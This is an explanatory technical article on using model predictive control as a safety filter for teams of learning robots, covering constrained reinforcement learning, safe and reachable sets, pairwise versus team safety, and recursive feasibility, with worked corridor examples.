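# Model predictive control as a safety filter in multi-agent reinforcement learning

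## Learning teams, state limits and predictive control

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, drones or vehicles, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Model predictive control is an older technique from control engineering. The controller uses a mathematical model to forecast a system's motion, plans a short sequence of inputs that keeps the system within stated limits, carries out the start of the plan, and then plans again. As a safety filter, the controller receives the actions the learning agents propose and, before they are carried out, replaces those that would end in a collision or break a physical limit.

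*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) describes optimal control as starting from models, objectives and the design of feedback laws, and reinforcement learning as starting from interaction and experience. A reinforcement learner therefore does not need a model of the machine it controls, but it has no safety guarantee, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out. A predictive controller can provide such a guarantee if it is given a model.

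### Several agents learning at once

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual formal model of a team with a common goal. At each time step the environment has a state s, which for a robot team means roughly all positions and speeds. Agent i does not see the state. It receives an observation oᵢ, a partial view, and picks an action aᵢ. The actions of all agents at that step, taken together, form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and the team collects a reward R(s, a), a single number that scores the step. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, nowadays usually a neural network that takes in the agent's observations so far. Learning adjusts the policies to raise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode:

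r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, for example, Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2023) train wheeled robots to move the centre of their formation to a target. Each robot's observation includes 40 laser distance readings and the distance and direction to two neighbours, the nearest obstacle and the target. Its action is a forward speed and a turning speed. The rewards differ a little between robots because each robot's reward depends on its own collisions and spacing, but all the robots are rewarded when the centre of the formation nears the target.

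A designer could treat such a team as one large agent with a single policy, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five robots with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. At the other extreme, each agent can learn alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment. That environment then changes during training because the teammates are also learning.

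Suppose two robots meet at a doorway that fits one. Waiting earns 0, and going earns 1 if the other robot waits or −10 if they collide. If the other robot waits 95% of the time, going earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average, so the robot should go. After more training, the other robot waits only 80% of the time. Going now earns 0.80 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.20 on average, so what the robot learned earlier is wrong. This problem is called non-stationarity, and according to Amato, it can keep the simplest independent learners from ever settling on stable values.

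Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a network called the critic estimates the return from every agent's observations, and often from their actions as well. Each policy uses only its own agent's observations, so the agents can act independently after training, without the critic. A critic that takes the joint action as input can assign separate values to "both go" and "one goes, one waits", and the immediate reward for each does not depend on how often the teammate waits. This reduces the instability caused by teammates' changing policies but does not remove it, because the value of later steps still depends on those policies.

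### Why exploration is dangerous on real robots

To discover better actions, an agent must try ones it has no reason yet to prefer. A common method is to pick a random action with small probability and the best-known action otherwise. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this on a cart that learns to swing up and balance a pole, and note that performance during training is erratic and can get worse for a while before it improves. In a simulator, a bad trial only requires a reset.

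The more robots a team has, the more often at least one of them makes a random move. If each of five robots explores independently on 10% of its steps, about 41% of joint actions contain at least one random move (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). A robot that drives well can still be hit by one that is exploring.

Some laboratories limit damage during learning by building sturdier robots. *The Open Ant* (2026) presents a legged robot with large motors for its size and joint limits that prevent it from striking itself, so it can flail for hours without damage. The paper adds that more complex robots could need substantially more effort, and joint limits seem unlikely to stop one robot from driving into another. *SLAC* (2025) notes that learning with no notion of safety can cause irreversible damage to less robust hardware.

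The usual solution is to train in simulation, which is also faster. Dawood and colleagues estimate that their 25 hours of simulated training would have taken about 100 hours on real robots. But learned policies often exploit a simulator's errors. In early experiments for *The Open Ant*, policies exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics instead of learning movements that worked on the robot. Safe behaviour in simulation is therefore only weak evidence that a policy will be safe when it first runs on hardware.

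### Average cost and every-step limits

The simplest precaution is a penalty in the reward. *SLAC* penalises large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force. Penalties discourage these things but don't rule them out. In the doorway example, the collision penalty was ten times the prize, and the best choice was still to go and accept a 5% chance of a crash. Even with a penalty 100 times the prize, going is still the best choice whenever the chance of a crash is below about 1%.

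A more principled approach separates safety from reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step carries a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0 alongside its reward, and the policy must keep the expected total within a budget d:

E[c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + …] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many episodes. For teams, *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses one cost shared by all agents and one budget per episode. Other versions give each agent its own cost and threshold.

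*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a state constraint as h(s) ≤ 0, which must hold at every step. For example, if robots must stay at least one metre apart, h(s) can be 1 minus the smallest distance in metres between any two of them. The states that satisfy the inequality form the constraint set.

A policy can keep its expected cost within the budget and still violate the constraint in some episodes. Suppose every step on which two robots are less than a metre apart has a cost of 1, and the budget is d = 2 per episode. A policy sends the team through a narrow shortcut, where the robots stay at least a metre apart in nine episodes out of ten but spend ten steps too close together in the other. The expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is half the budget, but one episode in ten contains violations, any of which could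 be a crash.

Tightening the budget to d = 0.5 still allows the same failure in 5% of episodes, and only d = 0 rules it out. Many formulations, including the one in *DeepSafeMPC* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2024), also discount the cost just as they discount the reward. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 then counts for about 13% as much as one at the start, even though it can do just as much damage to the robot.

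Learning agents do incur cost that a limit allows. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trains teams of agents that each control some of the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. Its method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight according to whether the cost is over or under the limit. After 100,000 interactions the mean cost was 0.0. It then rose as the policy accepted more cost to gain more reward. In one of the two ways of dividing up the joints, it exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions before falling back below it. The method is designed to allow the rise below the limit, since it gives the agents no significant penalty for cost in that range.

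Average-cost limits suit quantities that add up, such as energy use or wear, but they are the wrong tool for collisions. Amato makes a similar distinction between bounds on expected cost, which still allow individual violations, and methods that block unsafe actions at every step, which matter when agents learn on real hardware. CMIX, a method Amato describes, has a separate bound for each time step, but it turns that bound into a reward penalty, so the bound still holds only in expectation.

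Schoellig and colleagues note that, under uncertainty, limits that must hold at every step may be impossible to satisfy strictly or may force excessive caution. Such limits also require looking ahead, because a robot can be within them now but already moving too fast to stop before it breaks them. This motivates the idea of a safe set, the states from which a team can keep satisfying the limits. Predictive control looks ahead in this way.

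### Model predictive control, step by step

At each time step the controller runs through the same cycle:

1. Measure or estimate the current state s₀.
2. Use the model f to predict where a candidate sequence of inputs a₀, a₁, …, a_{N−1} would lead, with s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i). The number of steps N is the horizon.
3. Among the sequences whose predicted states and inputs respect every limit, find the one that scores best on some objective, such as reaching a target quickly or saving energy.
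4. Apply a₀ only, throw the rest of the plan away, and start again from the newly measured state.

Engineers also call model predictive control receding-horizon control, because the prediction window moves forward at each time step and always ends N steps ahead.

A small example shows why discarding most of a good plan is not wasteful. A robot at position 0 m moves at 2 m/s towards a line at 6 m, where it must stop without crossing. It moves at its current speed for each one-second step, after which its speed can rise by 1 m/s, stay the same or fall by 1 m/s. The objective is to get close to the line as early as possible. With a horizon of four steps, the best plan is to hold speed, brake, hold, brake. The predicted positions are 2, 4, 5 and 6 m, and the robot ends at rest on the line.

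The controller applies the first input, "hold". Something then nudges the robot forward, so the next measurement puts it at 3 m instead of the predicted 2 m, still moving at 2 m/s. If the robot followed the rest of the old plan, it would pass through 5 and 6 m and stop at 7 m, a metre over the line. The controller therefore makes a new plan from 3 m, which requires braking twice in a row. The robot passes 5 m and stops at 6 m.

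Replanning corrected the error here only because the robot still had enough room to stop. If the nudge had put it at 3.5 m, it would have reached 6.5 m before stopping, even under full braking, and no valid plan would have existed. Feedback can therefore guarantee safety only if the plan leaves a margin for errors of this size.

The controller also has to finish its search before the next input is due. On a typical quadrotor drone, the trajectory planner produces about 10 plans per second and the flight controller beneath it issues about 200 commands per second, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). The planner therefore has about a tenth of a second to solve each problem. A learned policy needs only one pass through a neural network to produce an action, because the heavy computation was done in training. This is one reason to let the policy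 handle the task and give the predictive controller a narrower job.

### Propose, correct, execute

In the layered arrangement, each agent's policy uses its observation to propose an action. The predictive layer then uses the measured state to search for a plan that begins with the proposed action and stays within the limits. If such a plan exists, the layer passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action it can find that begins a safe plan (a separate section covers the optimisation problem behind this search). The correction is the difference between the proposed and executed actions. The environment responds to the executed action with a new state, new observations and a reward, from which the agents learn, and the cycle repeats.

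Designs differ in where the layer runs and what it optimises. Dawood and colleagues give each robot its own predictive controller, while Wang and colleagues use a single central controller that plans the joint action with a neural network model. The central controller searches for the action that minimises a predicted cost, using the policies' proposal only as a starting guess. This objective does not keep the executed action close to the proposed one, so the controller may change even harmless proposals and is only loosely a filter in the sense described above.

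The layer can act during training, at deployment, or both. During training it protects the hardware from exploration and may also speed up learning. When Schoellig and colleagues restricted a pole-balancing cart to a stretch of track and filtered its actions throughout training, the cart stayed within the limit and reached high returns with fewer interactions than an unfiltered learner. That experiment used a single cart and a simpler one-step filter, so it is weak evidence about teams. A designer can also add the layer only at deployment, but the policies then face corrections they never encountered in training. Removing the layer after training saves computation, but safety then depends on what the policies have learned. Dawood and colleagues kept their filters on in both phases, then switched them off in simulation to test whether the trained robots still needed them. The robots still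 reached most of their targets, but they began to collide.

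## What counts as a safe state for a team

A filter needs a definition of which states are safe before it can check a proposed action. Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a straight corridor and must stay at least 1 m apart. Each can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². Each is moving at 2 m/s and the gap between them is 4 m, so they satisfy the distance requirement.

A robot that brakes from speed v at 1 m/s² travels v²/2 metres before it stops, which is 2 m here. Together the two robots need 4 m to stop and must end up at least 1 m apart, so they need a gap of 5 m but have only 4 m. Even if both brake as hard as they can, the gap shrinks to 1 m after one second, with each robot still moving at 1 m/s.

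*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines an inevitable collision state, a term from robotics, as one from which every path the vehicle can follow eventually enters a forbidden state.

### How the sets nest

Let the safety margin g(s) be the smallest gap between any two robots in state s, minus 1 m. This is the earlier constraint function h with its sign reversed, so that positive means safe. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the team takes joint action a in state s.

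- The constraint set C is the one defined earlier, now written as g(s) ≥ 0.
- A safe set, or controlled invariant set, is a part S of C that the team can stay inside for ever: for every state s in S, some joint action a puts f(s, a) back in S.
- The largest safe set S* is the union of all safe sets.
- A recoverable state is one from which a given backup policy, such as full braking by every robot, reaches the terminal set T without leaving C. T is a safe set that the designer already knows, for example all robots at rest and at least 1 m apart. Let R be the set of all recoverable states.

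The union S* of all safe sets is itself a safe set, because any state in it belongs to some safe set S, and the action that keeps the team in S also keeps it in S*. S* also contains every state from which the team can obey the rules forever, because the states along such a path form a safe set. Control theorists call S* the viability kernel, which *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes as the complement of the set of states that lead to failure.

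The four sets nest as follows:

T ⊆ R ⊆ S* ⊆ C

A state in T is recoverable in zero steps, so T lies in R. R lies in S* because R is a safe set. If a recoverable state is in T, some action keeps the team in T. If it is not, the backup policy's next action moves the team one step along a path that reaches T without breaking a rule, so the next state is recoverable too. S* lies in C because every safe set does.

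These sets differ in the corridor example. The state with a 4 m gap is in C but not in S*. A state with one robot standing still and the other approaching at 2 m/s from 2.5 m away is in S* but not in R. If both robots brake, the moving one needs 2 m to stop, which leaves a gap of only 0.5 m. But if the standing robot retreats while the other brakes, the closing speed falls by 2 m/s every second and reaches zero after one second, when the gap is 1.5 m. Both robots are then moving the same way at 1 m/s and can brake together without changing the gap.

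A pair of robots closing at u metres per second is in the largest safe set exactly when the gap between them is at least 1 + u²/4 metres. This assumes that the corridor is long enough for the retreat and that the robots can change their acceleration at any moment. A controller that acts in discrete steps needs a slightly larger gap.

In the retreat example, full braking by the moving robot is safe only if the standing robot backs away, so neither robot's action is safe or unsafe by itself. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe actions in a state as those after which every possible next state lies in S*. For a team, these are joint actions, and a robot that does not know what its neighbour will do cannot always identify its own part of a safe joint action.

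### Why safe pairs do not make a safe team

Suppose a robot is at rest in the corridor with a neighbour 2.5 m away on each side, both approaching at 2 m/s. The middle robot and its left neighbour are safe as a pair, because the middle robot can retreat to the right and leave 1.5 m between them. The middle robot and its right neighbour are also safe as a pair, because the middle robot can retreat to the left. The two outer robots are just safe as a pair, since they are 5 m apart and need 5 m.

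The team still cannot stay safe. The outer robots will close at least 4 m of the 5 m between them before they can stop, leaving at most 1 m, but the middle robot needs 1 m on each side, or 2 m in total. With 3 m on each side, the outer robots could have stopped in time while the middle one stayed where it was.

If the whole team is safe, every pair in it is safe, because the joint actions that keep all the robots apart also keep each pair apart. But a team can be unsafe even when every pair is safe, because avoiding collisions in different pairs may require conflicting actions from the same robot. For example, a robot between two others might have to retreat in both directions at once.

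In the literature on reachability, a "leaky corner" is the set of states that pass every pairwise safety test but from which the team as a whole cannot stay safe. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three simulated air taxis. One flies at 110 knots towards two others, about 1.3 and 1.4 km away. Every pair starts inside its own largest safe set, and all three aircraft try to avoid each other, but they still come closer than the required distance.

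Finding these states without analysing the whole team from scratch is an open problem. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) shows that analysing the parts separately gives the exact answer for the whole system when the system fails only if every part is in its own unsafe set at once. Collisions are the opposite case, because the team fails if even one pair gets too close. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) left that case out as more complicated, and nine years later Choi and colleagues still listed it as unsolved.

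They do prove a conservative substitute for a single agent. The agent must be pairwise safe with every neighbour, and safety may depend on the agent's help with at most one of them. The agent can then cooperate with that neighbour, while the others can stay clear whatever it does. The test correctly rejects the three-robot state, because both outer robots need the middle one to retreat. But it covers only one agent's conflicts. The neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with each other, and ruling that out would mean checking a number of combinations that grows very quickly with the size of the team.

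How often the gap matters depends on the vehicle. Choi and colleagues put a pairwise filter on small simulated drones, which can stop in mid-air, and saw no violations except in episodes that began with one. They also tested simulated air taxis, which cannot fly slower than 30 m/s. Even with the same kind of filter and policies trained to avoid crowding, eight taxis merging into one corridor were too close in 0.021% of recorded data, and sixteen at a crossing in 0.056%. Leaky corners may not explain all of these violations, since the filter also corrected for only the most urgent neighbour at a time.

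### Computing the largest safe set

The most direct way to avoid leaky corners is to compute S* for the whole team. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis does this with a value function V(s), the best worst-case margin the team can achieve from state s. If the team plays as safely as possible for ever, V(s) is the smallest margin it will ever have. The function satisfies an equation that *CrossSafe* (2026) gives in this form:

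V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

The worst margin from state s onward, V(s), is the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin after the best available action. The largest safe set is the set of states with V(s) ≥ 0.

An algorithm can compute V by starting with V = g and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, looking one step further ahead each time. For the two robots 4 m apart, the current margin is 3 m. The best achievable minimum margin is 0 over the next second and −1 m over the next two seconds, when the robots come to rest touching. Looking further ahead does not change this value. From 5 m apart, the same calculation settles at 0, so that state is on the boundary of the safe set.

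The usual method stores V in a table, with one entry for each point on a grid over all states. This scales poorly because the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For two robots in a long corridor, only the gap and the closing speed matter, so 100 grid points for each gives 10,000 entries. Three robots have two gaps and two closing speeds, which makes 100 million entries, and five robots need 10¹⁶.

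Choi and colleagues computed the value function for a pair of air taxis, whose relative state has five variables, within an hour on one graphics processor. A third taxi would add four variables. With 50 grid points per variable, the grid would grow by a factor of 50⁴, or about 6 million, and a computation that took an hour would take roughly 700 years.

Researchers have tried to reduce this computation by splitting systems into parts, approximating the boundary of the set, or training a neural network to replace the table, as *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) describes. Splitting works well for some linear systems, though it makes the safe set slightly conservative, but for collisions within a team the leaky corner problem recurs. Learning is therefore the main remaining option for computing a large joint safe set.

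### Learning a joint safe set

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) proposes a way for a team to learn such a set while it learns its task. The method combines all safety requirements into one margin, the smallest of their individual margins, so it evaluates the three-robot state as a whole rather than pair by pair. Each agent has two policies, one trained only to keep the team safe and the other trained to earn reward.

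The safety value of a joint safety policy π is the smallest discounted margin along the path it produces:

V^π(s₀) = min over t of γₕ^(t+1) g(s_t)

Strictly, the value is an infimum, the greatest lower bound of the terms, because the path never ends. The factor γₕ lies between 0 and 1 and guarantees that repeated updates converge to a unique answer. It does not change the sign of any term, so the value is non-negative exactly when the path never breaks a rule. The states with a non-negative value form the policy's safe set.

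The method improves the policy by letting one agent at a time choose the action with the best safety value while the others keep theirs. For the earlier team of five robots with ten actions each, this takes 50 evaluations per state instead of 100,000. Li and Azizan prove that these updates never lower the safety value and that they converge to a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can make safer by changing only its own part.

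This is weaker than finding the safest joint policy. Suppose two robots carry a beam towards a pillar. If both steer left, they pass it safely, with a value of 0. If both steer right, the beam scrapes the pillar, with a value of −0.5. If they steer in different directions, they drop the beam, with a value of −1. The first robot starts with "left" and the second with "right". If the first robot updates first, it switches to "right" because −0.5 is higher than −1. Neither robot can then improve the value by changing alone, so the method would mark the state as unsafe. If the second robot had updated first, it would have switched to "left" and found the safe solution.

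The learned set is therefore always safe in theory but may be smaller than S*. Li and Azizan call it a "maximal identifiable" set and note that it depends on the starting policy and the order of updates.

When the team is inside the set found so far, the task policies choose the highest-return actions that keep it there. Outside the set, they copy the safety policies. The agents also update these policies one at a time, so each agent always has at least one safe choice, its current action. The result is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the team's return by changing its own policy without breaking the shared constraint.

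The proofs apply to finite sets of states and actions. In the first version of the paper, released in November 2024, Li and Azizan said that the results extend to general compact spaces, which would include bounded continuous ones. The current version drops this claim but extends the results to random transitions. Because robots have continuous positions and speeds, the method for robots replaces the exact tables with neural networks and enforces the constraint through an adjustable penalty weight. Li and Azizan acknowledge that this method does not in general keep the strict guarantee.

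The discount in the value function also makes some unsafe states hard to distinguish from safe ones. It shrinks distant margins towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0, and a state that leads to a 1 m violation 500 steps later has a value of about −0.0065 if γₕ is 0.99. An exact table preserves this difference, but a small error in a network's estimate is enough to misclassify a state.

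Li and Azizan tested the method on three simulated robots: a flat two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". In each of six tasks, two to four agents shared control of one robot's joints. The constraints included a speed limit and a maximum tilt for HalfCheetah, and walls that the ant had to avoid. Over five training runs per task, two standard methods that don't account for safety violated the constraints heavily. The new method earned much higher returns than two earlier safe-learning methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with equal or fewer violations. On the ant, its returns were close to those of the better unconstrained method.

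These results are encouraging about the trade-off between return and violations, but they provide little evidence about whether the method can keep separate robots apart, because the agents were joints of one body and could not drive into each other. Returns and violation counts also don't measure how much of the largest safe set the method found. On HalfCheetah, the agents first learned to run fast, heavily violating the speed limit, and only later slowed down. A team learning on real hardware would need a separate filter during that early phase.

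Later work has not settled how Li and Azizan's method compares with newer ones. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) uses a similarly divided HalfCheetah and tasks with three separate moving agents. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses continuous-time versions of similar tests. Both papers include MAPPO-Lagrangian as a baseline, but neither lists Li and Azizan's method as one.

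Learned sets can also fail when the team grows. Choi and colleagues trained DG-PPO, a method that learns a safety function together with the policy, on four simulated drones. Drones were too close in 0.04% of the recorded data when four flew in a larger space, and in 9.1% when eight crossed between two lines. A hand-designed safety function that ignored the drones' acceleration limits did about as badly, at 8.8%, so the problem is not limited to learned functions. Choi and colleagues' own filter, which uses the computed value function for pairs, had no such violations in either test.

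The problem also arises outside teams. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which learns safe policies from a similar value function, warns that its learned approximation does not guarantee safety.

### Safe sets made by hand

A designer can avoid both the giant table and the approximation error by choosing a small set of states and proving it safe. The states in which all robots are at rest and at least 1 m apart form a safe set for a team of any size, because the robots can stay where they are. A backup policy of full braking extends this set to all recoverable states.

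When each robot has a fixed backup policy, such as braking, checking every pair of robots is enough to show that the team is safe. Each robot's braking path is the same in every check, so the checks cannot assume that it makes different manoeuvres to avoid different neighbours. A team of ten robots needs 45 checks, each confirming that a pair stays at least 1 m apart while braking. In the three-robot example, each outer robot needs 2 m to stop and must stay 1 m from the middle robot, so a gap of 2.5 m is too small and the check correctly rejects the state.

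*Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013) treats a state as safe if the vehicles at a junction can brake without colliding. Its planner gives each pair of vehicles a fixed order of passage, and the paper proves that vehicles that start in a safe state under this planner remain in one at every later time step. Model predictive shielding, a method for teams of learning agents, allows an action only after simulating the backup policy to check that the team could still recover.

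Hand-made safe sets are conservative. A set based on full braking excludes the state with one robot at rest and the other 2.5 m away, although a retreat would keep the pair safe. "All at rest" is not an option for air taxis, so the designer would need something like separate circling patterns. Control barrier functions are another hand-made approach, in which the designer finds a function that is non-negative on a safe set and limits how fast it may fall at each step. Schoellig and colleagues note that this usually takes less computation than reachability analysis but generally covers only part of the largest safe set, and that a valid function is hard to construct for nonlinear systems.

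A predictive safety filter can use a small terminal set because it searches for a new path into that set at every step instead of relying on one backup policy. For the pair 2.5 m apart, it can find the retreat that a full-braking policy leaves out and bring both robots to rest with 1.5 m between them. Its horizon must cover at least two seconds because the moving robot needs that long to stop.

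## How a predictive safety filter corrects actions

An ideal filter would change the team's actions as little as possible over its whole future. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues write this ideal as an optimisation problem and explain that a filter can rarely solve it because the policies' later proposals are unknown, some starting states have no safe future, and the total correction over an endless run may be infinite.

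At every time step, a predictive safety filter makes the smallest correction it can to the current joint action, planning only far enough ahead to reach a terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed the filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* as a layer between a learner and the machine it controls, so that any reinforcement learning algorithm could be used without modification.

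### The optimisation problem

Let s be the current joint state, â the joint action the policies propose, and A the set of joint actions within the robots' physical limits. The filter looks for a plan of N joint actions, where a(i) is the action planned for i steps ahead and s(i) is the predicted state at that moment. It minimises

‖a(0) − â‖²

subject to these conditions, for every i from 0 to N − 1:

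- s(0) = s, so the plan starts where the team is
- s(i+1) = f(s(i), a(i)), so the plan follows the model
- a(i) ∈ A, so no robot exceeds its limits
- s(i) ∈ C, so the team breaks no rule on the way
- s(N) ∈ T, so the plan ends in the terminal set

The objective ‖a(0) − â‖² is the sum of all the robots' squared corrections. If the actions include quantities with different units, such as steering angles and accelerations, the designer gives each a weight. The team executes only a(0), as in any predictive controller. The plan includes later actions only to show that the team can continue safely after a(0), and they don't appear in the objective. If a safe plan can start with the proposed action â, the correction is zero.

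When the model is linear and every limit is a linear inequality, the filter's optimization problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve quickly and exactly. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this case. Robots in a corridor fit it because they can't pass each other, so the distance rule is a linear limit on the difference between two positions. On an open floor, one robot can pass another on either side, so the problem is no longer convex. A solver may then choose a safe plan that passes on the side requiring a larger correction.

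### The corridor, worked through

Two robots 5.5 m apart drive towards each other in a corridor, each at 1.5 m/s. As before, they must stay at least 1 m apart and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². A time step lasts 0.5 s, and both policies propose full acceleration, +1 m/s².

To keep the algebra short, suppose that after this one step both robots brake fully, in continuous time, until they stop. The only unknowns are then a₁ and a₂, the two robots' accelerations during the step. Robot i travels 0.75 + 0.125aᵢ metres in the first half second and reaches a speed of 1.5 + 0.5aᵢ. It needs another (1.5 + 0.5aᵢ)²/2 metres to stop. In total it covers

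0.75 + 0.125aᵢ + (1.5 + 0.5aᵢ)²/2 = [(aᵢ + 3.5)² + 2.75] / 8

metres. Together the robots can use up 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 m. Adding their two distances and multiplying by 8 gives

(a₁ + 3.5)² + (a₂ + 3.5)² ≤ 30.5

The permitted joint actions are the part of a disc centred on (−3.5, −3.5) that lies within the acceleration limits. The proposal (1, 1) gives 40.5 on the left-hand side, which exceeds 30.5, so it is outside the disc. The closest point of the disc lies on the straight line from (1, 1) to the centre, where a₁ = a₂ = a. On the disc's edge, 2(a + 3.5)² = 30.5, so a = √15.25 − 3.5 ≈ 0.41. The filter therefore lets both robots accelerate at about 0.41 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

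Other joint actions are also safe. For example, robot 1 could accelerate at the full 1 m/s² if robot 2 braked at 0.30 m/s² or more. The filter rejects this option because its squared correction is 1.69, compared with 0.71 for the equal split. As in the retreat example, each robot's safe limit depends on what the other robot does.

Assuming full braking does not change the correction for this proposal. The largest safe set, which also allows retreats, contains every joint action with a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.81, and the closest one to (1, 1) is again 0.41 each. The two filters differ when the agents propose very different actions. For example, the largest safe set allows (1, −0.25), but the braking filter corrects it.

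### Why there is always a next plan

Suppose the filter has found a plan a\*(0), …, a\*(N−1) with predicted states s\*(0), …, s\*(N), the last of which is in T. Because T is a safe set, it has a terminal controller κ, a rule whose action κ(s) respects the robots' limits and keeps the team in T. If the robots are at rest, κ keeps them still.

The team executes a\*(0). If the model is exact, it arrives at s\*(1). Now take the old plan, drop its first action and append one action from the terminal controller:

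a\*(1), …, a\*(N−1), κ(s\*(N))

This plan starts from the team's actual state. It passes through s\*(1), …, s\*(N−1), which were in C according to the old plan, and s\*(N), which is in T and therefore in C. Its new last state is in T because κ keeps the team there. Every action is within the limits. The filter's problem therefore has a solution at the next step and, by the same argument, at every step after that. This property is called recursive feasibility, and it means the team never leaves C.

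The shifted plan takes no account of what the policies propose next, and the filter will usually find a plan that starts closer to the new proposal. The proof only needs the shifted plan to exist. It doesn't depend on the policies, so the guarantee holds for an untrained network as much as for a trained one. This is valuable because testing a learned controller thoroughly takes so much work. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that validating an automated car by testing alone would take hundreds of millions of miles.

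Let X_N be the set of states from which the filter's problem has a solution. The proof shows that X_N is a safe set, so T ⊆ X_N ⊆ S\* ⊆ C. The filter tests one state at a time by trying to solve the problem from that state, so it never computes the whole set.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires an exact model, because the shifted plan is valid only if the team reaches s\*(1). In the corridor, after the corrected step, the robots are 3.90 m apart and moving at 1.70 m/s, and only full braking is safe. If the brakes deliver 0.95 m/s² instead of 1, the robots stop 0.85 m apart. Robust filters plan with a margin for such errors, usually a tube around the planned path.

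The filter also needs the full joint state, including every robot's speed, whereas each policy needs only its own agent's observation. If both robots are moving at 1.6 m/s but the filter measures 1.5, it still lets them accelerate at 0.41 m/s². Even with full braking from then on, they stop about 0.55 m apart, so errors of 0.1 m/s remove nearly half of the required distance. Wabersich and colleagues assume throughout that the state is measured directly and do not address estimation.

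The guarantee is proved by induction, so it covers only teams that start in X_N. If the robots are 4 m apart and each moving toward the other at 2 m/s when the filter is switched on, its optimization problem has no solution and it returns no action. Every random starting position used in training therefore needs to be checked. Some published tests without violations include such a check. In the simulated experiments in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) kept only starting states from which the standard filter could satisfy the constraints.

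Without a terminal set, a plan can stay in C for the whole horizon and still lead to a state from which no safe plan exists. In the corridor example with a two-step horizon and no terminal set, the plan "accelerate fully, then brake" leaves the robots 2 m apart after one second, so the filter passes the proposed +1 m/s² unchanged. After the first half-second step, the robots are 3.75 m apart and moving at 2 m/s. Even two steps of full braking would then leave only 0.75 m between them, so the filter cannot find a plan that stays in C.

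A terminal set must also suit the surroundings. Robots at rest are safe in an empty hall, but not where a forklift can drive into them. Computing a reachability-based safe set for every newly observed environment takes too long, so Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains a network to supply the terminal constraint from the robot's current observations. The network predicts only a nonnegative amount to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the predicted set never overlaps an obstacle that the robot has represented. Controllers with this constraint avoided collisions better than ones with geometric or hand-designed constraints, especially with short horizons. However, the proof requires the terminal set to be invariant, which is a stronger condition than not overlapping obstacles.

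Finally, the solver has to find a plan before the next action is due, and the proof shows only that one exists. Some predictive controllers pick from a finite number of randomly sampled paths instead of solving the problem. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) notes that these controllers generally lack recursive feasibility, since the samples may miss every safe path.

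### When the solver returns nothing

The simplest protection against a slow or failed solver is to store the last plan and have the team carry out its next action if no new plan arrives. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) does this for linear systems and adds feedback that pulls the real path back towards the planned one. Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear version solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter, for which the rest of the old plan is a valid solution. If this fallback lasts for N steps, the team reaches the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. Once a full-length plan exists again, the filter returns to normal. All the robots must follow the same stored plan, because each robot's part is safe only if the others carry out theirs.

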